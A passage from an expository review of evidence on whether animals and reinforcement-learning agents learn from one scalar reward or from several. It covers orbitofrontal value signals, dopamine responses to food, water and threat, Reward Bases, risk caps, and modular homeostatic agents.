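In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that none of these findings requires a value signal. By "value" they mean a number that the brain calculates for each option, on one scale for all goods, before it compares the options. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices tends to vary with it. Attention, surprise and the vigour of a movement all vary with it, and they all affect the same brain regions.

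Many of the neurons also respond differently to an option depending on what else is available. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that the neurons may reflect a preference the brain has already formed. Defenders of value signals reply that neurons have a maximum firing rate, so they may adjust their range to the options at hand. That would explain the result, but it would also weaken the idea of a common currency, because the same firing rate could represent different values on different occasions.

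Neurons that respond to the identity of a reward can also look like value neurons. Suppose a neuron fires at three different rates for three foods, in an order unrelated to their value. Of the six possible orders, one rises with value and one falls with it, so a third of such neurons would seem to follow value. With six rewards of different value, only about 1 in 360 would. Hayden and Niv's objection is therefore strong against experiments with few options and weaker against the recordings by Lak and colleagues, where different cues of equal value produced equal responses.

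An animal could choose well without storing the value of each option. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates how much reward the current situation will bring, while the actor stores only a tendency to take each action. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. When four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent always gets 3 drops, but the tendencies don't record that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

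People sometimes choose as if they had learned this way. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options was more rewarding and, separately, which of two others was less punishing. When later offered the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, people tended to pick the less punishing one, which had been the better choice in its original pair. Someone who had learned the value of each option would have picked the rewarding one.

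An actor-critic agent still learns from a scalar reward, because the critic needs one to calculate its error. Hayden and Niv accept that adding up different kinds of reward presupposes a common currency. Their argument therefore counts against the claim that the brain computes a value for each option when it chooses, but it is not evidence for or against the claim that the brain learns from a single reward.

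Recordings alone can't show whether these neurons cause choices, so defenders of value signals also cite experiments that change the neurons' activity. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) found that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex changed monkeys' choices. This result, published a few months before Hayden and Niv's paper, makes it harder to argue that the neurons play no part in choice, though stimulation could also have changed what the monkeys attended to. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that silencing the part of the region nearest the midline left rats' choices unchanged. The two results are compatible because they come from different species and may involve different parts of the region.

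Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode value or identity. An experimenter shows a monkey two cues that it has never seen together, each promising 0.1 ml of the same juice. Neurons that encode value should respond to the pair as they do to a single cue for 0.2 ml, but neurons that encode identity need not. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this.

They also propose changing a monkey's preference without changing what it gets, for example by showing it one option more often, and checking whether the neurons' responses stay the same. This test is less convincing because, if value is subjective, a monkey that has come to prefer an option values it more, and a neuron that truly encodes value should respond more to it.

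### Separate dopamine responses to food and water

Experiments on mice have compared hunger and thirst more directly. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) imaged single dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain. When thirsty mice had five minutes to drink, 22% of the neurons became active as they licked. About ten minutes after the first lick, with the bottle gone, 39% became active. This second wave came when the water would be reaching the blood. It also followed water pumped straight into the stomach, but not a drink salty enough to dehydrate the mice.

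Liquid food pumped into the stomach activated 10% of the neurons during the infusion and 13% afterwards. How strongly a neuron responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to food at the same stage. The researchers also measured dopamine at seven sites. Licking food or water raised dopamine at many of them. Food in the gut raised it mainly in the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in learning about flavours, whereas water in the gut raised it in several other areas as well. If all dopamine neurons signalled the same single value, dopamine should have risen and fallen similarly at every site.

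Grove and colleagues tested whether mice learn from the second wave by connecting a drinking spout to a pump that sent fluid into the stomach. The pump delivered water when a mouse licked one flavour and salt solution when it licked another. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with water. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons only after the drink was gone, from minute 10 to minute 60, the mice did not learn this preference.

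Keramati and Gutkin's theory needs something to correct the relief an animal expects from a taste, and the second wave comes at the right time to do this. The result may also explain why McFarland's birds did not learn to peck for water delivered through a tube. Grove and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train animals with stomach infusions alone had failed, and suggest that changes in hydration are better at teaching animals about flavours.

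These findings are good evidence for separate teaching signals, but the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in general, including those that respond to food. To complete the argument, they would have to silence only the neurons that respond to water and show that the mice still learn about food. It is also unclear whether the second wave is a prediction error. If it is, it should shrink as a mouse learns what a drink will do, whereas a wave that stays the same size is closer to a signal of the reward itself.

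Grove and colleagues also traced the inputs to these neurons. Information about water arrives through the lateral hypothalamus, and silencing neurons there blocked the dopamine response. Activating neurons that cause thirst had little effect on dopamine by itself, but it increased the later response to water. Activating neurons that cause hunger did the same for the response to nutrients. The dopamine response therefore depends on both what entered the body and how much the mouse needed it, as in the simple models that multiply the size of a meal by the level of deprivation.

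In 2025, Lilian Weber and colleagues went further and argued that the signal that keeps food rewarding arises inside the body during digestion. Like the hypothalamic pathway, this signal concerns the inputs to dopamine neurons. The body could send separate signals about food and water, and the brain could still combine them into one reward.

### Shared dopamine responses to cues

In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) looked at an earlier stage, when a mouse learns that food or water is available. One tone meant food and another water. The table shows the average peak in dopamine neuron activity after each tone in 11 mice, in standard deviations of the signal.

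| State of the mice | Water tone | Food tone |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Hungry | 4.6 | 7.6 |

The response was much larger when the tone matched the mouse's need, but single-neuron imaging showed that most neurons responded to both tones (62% of 69 neurons in thirsty mice and 72% of 84 in hungry mice). Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other, although this explained less than a third of the variation between neurons. That relationship could also arise if some neurons are more responsive to everything.

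The researchers then made well-fed mice hungry by switching on the neurons in the hypothalamus that drive eating. The average response of single neurons to the food tone rose from 2.4 to about 6, while the response to the water tone did not change detectably. If hunger had made the dopamine neurons themselves more excitable, both responses should have grown. Hunger must therefore act on information about food before it reaches the dopamine neurons, so this is a clear case of separate inputs to a common signal. Homeostatic reinforcement learning predicts the same pattern.

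The two sets of results are compatible, because a mouse may use dopamine differently before and after it eats or drinks. When it hears a tone, it has to decide whether food or water is worth the effort, and a common scale makes that easier. Ten minutes after drinking, it may also have eaten, and a separate signal for water would help it credit the drink rather than the food for relieving its thirst.

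A group of dopamine neurons may also carry information that single neurons do not. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) trained rats to expect one of two equally liked flavours, then switched the flavour. The value had not changed, so an error in value alone should have been zero, but the neurons fired more. No single neuron's response distinguished the two flavours. The pattern across 30 neurons did, but only in the first trials after a switch, before the rats had learned to expect the new flavour.

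Human brain imaging gave a similar result. Researchers could tell from midbrain activity whether an unexpected food odour was sweet or savoury about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These experiments suggest a teaching signal with more than one dimension. But flavours are not needs, so the experiments do not show that each need has its own signal. The brain regions that receive this pattern of activity also may not use it.

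### Water and sugar memories in fruit flies

Fruit flies provide the clearest evidence for separate teaching signals. Different types of dopamine neuron serve different regions of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for remembering smells, and researchers can study each type separately. Lee, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states*, list the types that flies need in order to remember which smell came with water or sugar:

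| Reward | Types needed for short-term memory | Types needed for long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Water | γ4 | β′1 |
| Sugar | γ4 and β′2 | α1, β1, β2 and γ5 |

The long-term memories depend on entirely different neurons, so a fly does not learn everything from one number. The short-term memories share one type of neuron, γ4, so the separation is only partial. A fly's brain is also organized very differently from a mammal's. The table does not show how a fly that is both hungry and thirsty chooses between the two smells, so the fly could learn from separate signals and still compare the results on one scale.

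Lee and colleagues kept flies without water for 16 hours or without food for 24 hours. Neither treatment changed the background activity of any of the 13 types of dopamine neuron they examined. Earlier studies found that hunger changes how some of these neurons respond to smells, so hunger in flies may work as it does in mice, by changing the response to a cue. However, the method measures activity over long periods and could have missed brief changes.

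### Dopamine and threat

If dopamine carried a single reward prediction error, an unexpected threat should reduce its release. Some recordings in monkeys seem to contradict this. When one picture predicted a reward and another an unpleasant event, about 40% of dopamine neurons became more active at the second picture. But Alikaya and colleagues point out that far fewer did so when a sound predicted the reward, which suggests that many of the neurons had responded to the resemblance between the pictures. Some dopamine neurons also fire within 50 to 90 milliseconds of almost any sudden event, before their response reflects the event's value. In *Updating dopamine reward signals*, Schultz (2013) concluded that punishment does little to activate dopamine neurons once experimenters control for such factors.

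Evidence from the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, is harder to explain this way. In 2018, William Menegas and colleagues reported that dopamine activity in this region in mice rose with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but did not track the value of rewards. Mice avoided an option that switched this activity on, whereas animals work to switch on many other dopamine neurons. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply this region, mice still backed away from a new or intense stimulus at first but did not keep avoiding it. These neurons therefore seem to provide a separate teaching signal, which mice need to learn to avoid threats.

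Iku Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2025) put a moving object in the way of mice that were seeking a reward. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum made the mice avoid the object even when they lost the reward by doing so. This suggests that threats have some control over action that is separate from the control rewards have. A model with a single reward could produce the same behaviour with a large enough penalty for danger, but it would not predict that more dopamine encourages approach in one region and avoidance in another.

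In his 2024 article, Schultz accepts that dopamine neurons carry several kinds of signal and argues that this does not challenge the role of prediction errors in maximizing reward. He is right that some dopamine neurons can carry a reward prediction error while others do something else. But if the other neurons' signals also drive learning, as they seem to in the tail of the striatum, then the animal does not learn from reward prediction errors alone.

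### Serotonin and the use of reward

Vamplew and colleagues mention serotonin, another chemical messenger, as important for pleasure and motivation, and they doubt that it or any other messenger could be a universal reward signal. But a second messenger need not carry a second reward. In 2002, Kenji Doya proposed that serotonin controls the discount factor, so that more serotonin makes delayed rewards count for more. In 2014, Kayoko Miyazaki and colleagues found that activating serotonin neurons made mice wait longer for food. This is evidence for separate control of action, here how long to wait, and it fits a single reward well because an agent with one reward also needs a discount factor.

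### What would count as finding a single reward

A reward signal should be equally large for expected and surprising drinks, as long as the animal is equally thirsty. A burst of dopamine that disappears once the animal expects its drink therefore cannot be the reward. The signal should also be the same for any two outcomes the animal treats as equally good, whether they involve food, water, warmth or safety. To test this, an experimenter could find how much food a mouse treats as equal to a drop of water, make the mouse thirstier, and measure again. The signal should change along with the mouse's choices.

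Replacing one reward with another would test whether dopamine neurons calculate their error from a single value signal. A mouse learns to expect water and instead gets an amount of food that it values equally. If the neurons use a single value signal, the error is zero and they should not respond, apart from any brief response to the surprise itself. If there are separate errors for food and water, the water neurons should stop firing while the food neurons fire. The average response could be zero in both cases, so the experimenter would have to record the neurons individually.

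Researchers would also need to change the signal and see what the animal learns. If a single reward signal trains the whole brain, blocking it should stop the animal from learning about food, water and danger. If blocking one group of neurons stops the animal from learning about water but not about food, the brain has separate teaching signals.

To test whether the brain uses a single reward, researchers need to find out whether the connections that control the choice between food and water receive the same signal for both. Finding separate neurons for food and water would not rule out a single reward, because both groups could release dopamine onto the same connections, which would then receive one total. In the experiments by Grove and colleagues, licking for food or water raised dopamine in many of the same regions, but food in the gut raised it mainly in the amygdala. The brain might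 therefore use one signal for the taste of a meal and several for its effects on the body.

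## How to tell several learning signals from several goals

An animal that learns about food and water from separate signals could still have a single goal. A learning signal is a number that changes what an animal expects or does. A goal is a ranking of the lives the animal might lead, including gambles between them. If a single reward would make the same policies best, the separate signals are a way of pursuing one goal. We cannot tell from dopamine recordings whether an animal has one goal, because that depends on how it would trade one need against another.

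### A separate value for each need

In *Reward Bases*, Beren Millidge and colleagues describe a learner with several signals and one goal. It receives a separate reward rᵢ for each type of outcome, such as food or water, and learns a separate value Vᵢ for each. Each value has its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(new state) − Vᵢ(old state)

To make a choice, the learner multiplies each value by a weight mᵢ, which reflects how much it needs that outcome now, and adds the results:

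V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose a rat has learned that lever A has a food value of 3 and a water value of 1, while lever B has a food value of 1 and a water value of 4.

| State of the rat | Weights (food, water) | Lever A | Lever B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 1, 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Thirsty | 0.2, 1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The rat switches from A to B as soon as it becomes thirsty, without relearning anything. A rat that had stored only the totals 3.2 and 1.8 would keep pressing A until experience changed them. Vamplew and colleagues count this quick adjustment among the main advantages of vector rewards.

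If the weights stay fixed, however, the separate values add up to the value that an ordinary learner would reach with the single reward m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The learner therefore has one goal, even though it computes a separate prediction error for each reward.

Keeping the values separate also saves memory. The squirrel would need only 200 values, one for food and one for water at each of its 100 places, instead of one for each of the 10,000 combinations of place, hunger and thirst.

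The method gives up some accuracy for these savings, because the learner weights all future rewards by its present needs. Suppose a squirrel has a hunger of 4 and its drive equals hunger squared. The first tiny bite reduces the drive at a rate of 8 per unit of food, so a weight of 8 is about right for that bite. But the same weight makes a four-unit meal worth 32, though eating it reduces the drive by only 16. The method therefore overvalues long runs of the same reward, unless the learner updates its weights and reconsiders its choices as it eats.

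The stored values also depend on how the animal behaved while it was learning. Suppose a squirrel was always hungry when it reached a certain crossroads, so it turned left to an oak and never right to a pond. Its water value for the crossroads is close to zero, and becoming thirsty will not change that. In a simulation by Millidge and colleagues, agents searched a room for whichever of three objects was valuable. When the researchers changed which object that was, the agents with separate values adapted quickly but still needed some retraining.

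### Rats that suddenly approach a salt cue

Some animals change their preferences without relearning. In a 2013 experiment, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that one lever appeared before sugar solution entered their mouths and another before unpleasantly salty water. They then gave the rats drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a condition the rats had never experienced. The rats approached the salt lever at once, before they could learn that salt now tasted good.

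A learner that stores one total value for each lever cannot do this, because its value for the salt lever is still negative. Letting the learner observe the state of its body does not automatically help, because it has never experienced that lever in that state. It would have to generalize correctly from states in which salt was unpleasant.

*Reward Bases* explains the change by assuming that rats have an inborn ability to track salt as a separate reward. Suppose the lever has a salt value of 5. If the weight on salt is −1 when the rat has enough, the lever is worth −5. If a shortage raises the weight to +2, the lever is worth 10. A weight proportional to the setpoint minus the current salt level would change sign even in an animal that had never been short of salt.

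Other explanations also fit the result. A rat could remember that the lever comes before salt and work out what salt would be worth to it now. An agent with Keramati and Gutkin's reward could do the same if it stored the expected effect of each cue on its body and recalculated the fall in drive whenever its needs changed. Millidge and colleagues accept that planning may contribute, but argue that a simpler mechanism is plausible because animals without a cortex, such as fruit flies, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. The experiment is strong evidence that rats store more than a single total value for each cue, but it does not show that they have more than one goal, because all of these explanations are compatible with a single reward that depends on the state of the body.

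A similar change appears in dopamine. In another experiment that the paper models, rats learned which lever brought food and which brought sucrose, then ate their fill of one of them. On the first trial afterward, before the rats had received that reward from its lever again, dopamine rose less for that lever. The model reproduces this, although the researchers chose its weights to fit the data.

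Matching the dopamine results also required multiplying each prediction error by the current need. In this version, the speed of learning depends on the square of the weight, so an animal learns nothing about an outcome whose weight is zero. The rats in the salt experiment could still learn because they disliked the salt, which made its weight negative. Rats trained with a weak salt solution they neither liked nor disliked should therefore not approach its lever when they later run short of salt. If they did, this version of the model would be wrong.

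### Looking for separate errors in single neurons

If the brain learns separate values, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type of reward than to another, even when the animal likes both equally. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in 19 neurons that Lak and colleagues had recorded in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that predicted 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 ml of juice, or 0.3 or 1.5 g of banana. Its two favourites were 0.9 ml of juice and 1.5 g of banana.

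If all the neurons carried the same error, those that responded strongly to the picture for the most juice should also have responded strongly to the one for the most banana. The correlation between the two responses was close to zero. When the researchers randomly mixed the trials for the two pictures, the correlation was higher in all 1,000 repetitions. The type of reward also changed how strongly 7 of the 19 neurons responded to value, compared with about one expected by chance. One neuron fired less than usual after the picture for 1.5 g of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward.

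Most neurons, however, responded to both rewards in different proportions, and all 19 tended to fire more as value increased. A brain could still learn from such mixtures. In a simulation, the researchers gave each dopamine neuron a random mixture of the errors for juice and banana and connected these neurons at random to the ones they trained. The network learned the correct value of each picture both when only juice mattered and when only banana did.

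The data still come from one monkey and do not separate hunger from thirst. The analysis also covers only the responses to pictures, which could differ between neurons for another reason.

### Different neurons with the same reward

Dopamine neurons could differ because each responds to different features of the situation, such as a sight, a sound or a position in a maze. In the feature-specific error model, published in 2024, reward is a single number, but each group of neurons calculates the part of the error that comes from its own features.

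Suppose a light and a tone come on together before a reward of 10, and the animal has learned to credit 6 to the light and 4 to the tone. Each group of neurons receives half of the reward signal, and γ is 1.

| Event | Light neurons | Tone neurons | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and tone come on | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reward arrives and both go off | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 |
| Both go off without a reward | −6 | −4 | −10 |

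The totals are the same as in the standard model. If dopamine from the two groups mixes before it reaches the connections it trains, the animal learns exactly as it would from a single error. Someone who recorded the groups separately would see two different signals, even though the animal has one reward and one goal.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a dopamine signal of the kind this model predicts. Dopamine neurons that project to one part of the striatum responded to visual features, and that part also receives visual information. But the responses could instead come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region involved in vision.

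The feature-specific model could also explain some of the differences among the monkey's neurons, since each reward had its own picture. Millidge and colleagues tested this by letting each neuron respond differently to each of the five pictures. After allowing for its extra parameters, this model fitted less well than one based on the value and type of reward. The evidence is useful but not decisive, because there were only two pictures for banana.

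A better test would deliver food and water without any cue. Under the feature-specific model, most neurons should respond similarly to both, because they share one reward signal. If neurons calculate separate errors for food and water, some should respond mainly to one or the other. Grove and colleagues found different responses after food and water reached the gut, which favours separate errors, at least at that late stage.

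### Adding up the advice of separate learners

Engineers can go further and give each need its own complete learner. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a design in which each learner has its own reward and estimates the value of every available action. A central arbitrator adds up the learners' estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

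Russell and Zimdars showed that this design reaches the best policy for the total reward when the learners use a method called Sarsa. It can fall short with Q-learning, because each learner then assumes that all later actions will be the best ones for its own reward. With Sarsa, each learner bases its estimates on the actions the whole agent actually takes.

Suppose a squirrel can go to a garden with 6 units each of food and water, or to a fork in the path. From the fork it can reach either 10 units of food or 10 units of water, but not both. If it goes to the fork, it will choose the food.

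| Destination | Food estimate | Water estimate | Sum | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, either method | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Fork, Q-learning | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Fork, Sarsa | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With Q-learning, each learner values the fork as if the squirrel will choose the option best for that learner, so the squirrel goes there and loses 2 units. With Sarsa, the water learner's value for the fork comes to reflect the squirrel's actual choice of food there, so the squirrel goes to the garden. In general, the sum of the learners' separate best outcomes is at least as large as the highest total that one course of action can achieve, and it is larger when no single course is best for every learner.

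When needs change, though, Sarsa has the same problem that arose at the crossroads. If the squirrel has always chosen food at the fork, the water learner gives the fork a value of 0, even if the squirrel is now desperate for water.

The result also requires the total reward to be a sum of separate rewards, which the drive formula provides only when m is 1.

The learners must also use comparable reward scales. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) studies a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 combinations of positions for the rabbit, the food and the wolf, whereas two separate learners, one for the food and one for the wolf, each face only 625. But multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by 10 makes its estimates outweigh the food learner's, and the rabbit does worse.

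No method of combining learners avoids this problem completely. Simpkins and Isbell describe a result, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that no method can meet all of five conditions when there are three or more actions. The method would have to work for any set of learners, choose an action that all of them preferred, ignore irrelevant options, give the same answer when one learner's scale changed, and never let one learner decide everything.

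Simpkins and Isbell therefore add another learner, the arbitrator, which decides whether to follow the food learner or the wolf learner in each situation. The arbitrator has its own single reward, which represents the good of the whole rabbit. So a designer who wants separate learners to serve the whole agent still has to compare their needs, either by putting their rewards on one scale or by giving the arbitrator a goal.

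### When a limit cannot be a reward

Some combinations of needs cannot be reduced to one reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that having several drives does not by itself prevent the reduction. A fixed formula combines the drives into one number, and if their importance changes with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. Their objection is that when a bodily variable has a lethal limit, its drive works more like a minimum requirement than a quantity to maximize. For example, an animal might gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a fixed level.

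Suppose a squirrel wants as much food as possible but will not accept more than a 5% risk of death. It can make trip A, make trip B, or toss a coin to decide between one of these trips and staying home, where it is safe but gets no food.

| Option | Average food | Risk of death | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip A | 10 | 8% | No |
| Trip B | 4 | 2% | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and home | 5 | 4% | Yes |
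| Coin toss between B and home | 2 | 1% | Yes |

The squirrel prefers B to A. But when it mixes each trip evenly with staying at home, both mixtures are within the cap, and it prefers the mixture with A because that one brings more food. This violates the independence axiom, because mixing the same third option into both A and B has reversed the preference.

An agent that maximizes the expected total of a single reward cannot produce this pattern. If B has a higher expected total than A, then half of B's total plus half of home's must be higher than half of A's plus half of home's. Bowling and colleagues had already shown that goals with a cap on an average can break the independence and continuity axioms.

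Such a goal can also make it best to act at random. If the squirrel tosses a coin between A and B, it gets 7 units of food on average at exactly 5% risk. Without a coin toss, the better of its two permitted choices is trip B, which brings only 4 units. An agent that maximizes a single reward in a standard reinforcement learning problem never needs to randomize, because at least one of the best policies always involves no randomness.

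The argument requires the cap to apply to the average risk of the whole plan. If the cap applied to each trip, the squirrel would refuse A whenever it had to choose a trip, even if a coin toss might have kept it at home. A single reward could produce that behaviour by penalizing any trip on which the squirrel saw signs of too much danger.

A lethal limit does not by itself put a cap on an animal's average risk of dying. A squirrel dies if its body temperature rises too far, but a single reward can account for this by giving a low score to any life that ends that way and averaging the scores over all the lives that might follow from a choice. Hamidi and Deacon's argument needs the further claim that the animal has a fixed cap on its probability of dying.

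### Death as a cost

A defender of scalar reward can assign death a negative value. If dying is as bad for the squirrel as losing L units of food, trip A is worth 10 − 0.08L and trip B is worth 4 − 0.02L. With L = 150, A is worth −2, B is worth 1 and staying home is worth 0. The squirrel chooses B, and it still prefers B to A when each trip is combined with a chance of staying home. If L is below 100 it chooses A, and if L is above 200 it stays home.

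Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor depend on what happens at each step, so a designer can set it to zero at death instead of picking L directly. When the squirrel dies, it then loses all the reward it would have received by staying alive. This works only if that future reward adds up to more than zero, so the reward can't consist entirely of penalties for hunger.

A cap on risk and a penalty for risk lead to different behaviour when the food at A increases. If trip A brings 20 units instead of 10 at the same 8% risk, a squirrel with L = 150 values the trip at 8 and takes it, but a squirrel with a 5% cap refuses it however much food there is. An experimenter could add food to a dangerous feeding place and see whether animals eventually go there. The mixing test would be more direct but harder to run, because the animals would have to learn small differences in risk without meeting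 real predators.

Hamidi and Deacon cite no animal that follows a cap. The neuroscience they cite concerns variation in dopamine signals and separate pathways that carry information from the body, so it supports several signals. Evolution also gives some reason to expect animals to trade off danger against gain. An animal that dies loses its future young, so selection should favour taking a greater risk when the gain in young outweighs that loss. Waite's gray jays seemed readier to go deep into a tube for raisins when they had stored less food, which fits a trade-off better than a fixed cap, although nobody knows how dangerous the tubes seemed to the jays.

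Even a clear violation of independence would not settle the matter. People break the axiom in experiments, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. An animal that switched from B to A after mixing might have a cap or might just judge small probabilities badly. The case for a cap would be stronger if the switch always occurred at the same level of risk and survived long practice.

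Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution breaks the completeness axiom, because there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. This is a reasonable claim about species with different ways of life. But a grasshopper may still be able to compare two leaves, and whether its needs can form one reward depends on comparisons of that kind.

### Needs in strict order

Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priority between needs, as in the squirrel that always puts safety above food. It prefers 10 units of food in safety to 4 units in safety, and either to a hawk attack.

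This breaks the continuity axiom, because no gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. Any chance of a hawk attack, however small, makes the gamble worse than 4 units of food in safety, and with no chance of an attack the gamble is better. In 1953, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, a vector (a list of numbers) can take the place of a single utility. The squirrel's goal needs such a vector. The squirrel would compare outcomes by the first number and look at the next only to break a tie.

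In practice, a squirrel that places a high enough value on its life can behave just like one that always puts safety before food. If no trip brings more than 10 units of food and the risks of death differ by at least 1 percentage point, a squirrel that values its life at 1,001 units of food will always choose the safer trip, because a 1-point difference in risk is worth 10.01 units. To tell the two squirrels apart, an experimenter would have to use smaller differences in risk or larger meals.

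A strict order of priorities would also serve an animal poorly. Leaving the nest nearly always carries some risk, so a squirrel that put immediate safety first would stay there and starve.

### Balanced lives and average lives

If we score each life by the lower of its food and water totals, a balanced life of (4, 4) beats the extremes of (10, 0) and (0, 10). No weighted sum of the totals can rank the balanced life above both extremes. When outcomes depend on chance, we must say exactly what the rule applies to.

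Suppose the squirrel tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme lives. On average it gets 5 units of food and 5 of water, so if the rule applies to the averages, the coin toss scores 5 and beats the balanced life. If the rule applies to each life, the coin toss scores 0, because the squirrel will have either no water or no food. An average of 5 units of water doesn't help an animal that lives only once and dies of thirst.

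A squirrel that needs both food and water in the same life does not require a vector goal. Scoring each life and then averaging the scores satisfies the four standard axioms, so a single reward can represent this goal, as long as the reward can depend on how much the squirrel has already eaten and drunk. A squirrel that cared only about its average food and water across lives would require a vector goal, because applying the rule to averages breaks independence, as the cap on risk does. Each extreme life is worse than the balanced one, but an even chance of either extreme is better than the balanced life.

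A reward that depends only on the latest step is more limited. Suppose a squirrel makes two stops a day, each with both nuts and water, and has to eat at one and drink at the other, in either order. At the second stop, drinking must bring more reward if the squirrel ate at the first, and eating must bring more if it drank. A reward that depends only on the squirrel's current choice cannot meet both conditions. Two rewards, one for eating and one for drinking, can express the goal as earning each at least once.

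Miura proved in 2022 that vector rewards can express more goals than a single reward when both depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues add that any goal that only vector rewards can express in this setting breaks at least one of their five axioms. An example with the same structure as the squirrel's two stops breaks the fifth axiom, and a richer description of the state solves the problem. The squirrel's bodily state can supply that description, because after a meal the squirrel is less hungry and values a drink more. Homeostatic models therefore already handle this case with a single reward.

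### Needs on different time scales

Vamplew and colleagues object that one reward signal cannot cover both pain and hunger. This objection fails if the two needs differ only in urgency. It would be stronger if the animal discounted future pain and future hunger at different rates.

Suppose a squirrel multiplies the value of future pain by 0.5 for each hour of delay, and the value of future relief from hunger by 0.9. If it raids a bird's nest, the parent pecks it at once (−10), and the eggs relieve its hunger an hour later (+6).

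| Time until the raid | Pain | Relief from hunger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | −2.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 hour | −5 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| None | −10 | 5.4 | −4.6 |

The squirrel plans two hours ahead to raid the nest, but it turns back when it arrives. If both needs had the same discount factor, a wait beforehand would shrink both amounts in the same proportion, so it could not change the sign of the total. The fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues likewise implies that an extra step at the start can reduce the difference between two futures but cannot reverse which one is better. A time-dependent reward could represent the squirrel's plan at any one moment, but it would have to change whenever the squirrel made a new plan.

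*Reward Bases* can give each need its own discount factor, and then it no longer matches a learner with one reward, even if the weights stay fixed. Millidge and colleagues note that people discount money much more slowly than food or water. That makes separate discount factors plausible, but none of the experiments they reanalyse measured discounting.

To test for several goals, an experimenter could measure how an animal discounts delayed food and how it discounts delayed relief from an unpleasant noise. The animal would then choose whether to accept both together, with the same extra delay added to each. Animals and people sometimes reverse their choices over time even when only one kind of reward is involved, so a reversal would not be enough unless it occurred at the delay that the two measurements predict.

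## How to compare single-reward and multi-drive agents in experiments

Researchers can build artificial agents that learn from either one reward signal or several and test them in the same environment, which they cannot do with a rat's brain. A monolithic agent has one learner, trained on one combined reward. A modular agent has a separate learner for each need and combines their outputs to choose an action. In the best-known comparison, the modular agent did better, but the two agents also had different goals, so the result is hard to interpret.

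### Four needs on a grid

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that walks around a grid with four resources. Each resource peaks at one corner of a square whose sides are 10 steps long, and falls to about 1% of its peak level three steps away. The agent sees its own cell and the eight around it. It starts in the centre, where it can detect practically nothing.

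The agent has four internal levels, one for each resource. They all start at 0.5 and have a setpoint of 5. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions and takes in whatever it finds there, while every level falls by 0.004. The resources never run out, so an agent that stayed in one corner would keep filling one level as the other three declined. Walking to the next corner lowers a level by only 0.04, so the task is easy once the agent knows where everything is. Learning this is hard because the agent has a single life of 30,000 steps and has to learn as it goes.

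The monolithic agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Its inputs were the resources in view and the four internal levels. The modular agent had four smaller networks with the same inputs, each rewarded for regulating only one level. It added up their estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total, as in the design by Russell and Zimdars. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, so neither had the advantage of a larger model.

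A Q-network usually has to take some actions at random to learn what they do. In most runs, both agents started by acting entirely at random and gradually reduced the share of random actions to 1%. The researchers varied how long this reduction took, from 1 step, which amounts to skipping it, to 10,000 steps.

### What the modular agent did better

Dulberg and colleagues scored each agent by adding up how far its four levels were from their setpoints, in either direction, and averaging this sum over the second half of the run. The monolithic agent did better with a longer random period. The modular agent did about equally well whatever the length, and with almost no random period it matched or beat the best monolithic agents.

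The modular agent also learned faster. Averaged over 50 agents of each kind, its levels settled first, while the monolithic agent's levels overshot their setpoints and took longer to return to them.

Halfway through these runs, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had seen before. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the monolithic agent's other levels were disrupted and did not clearly recover.

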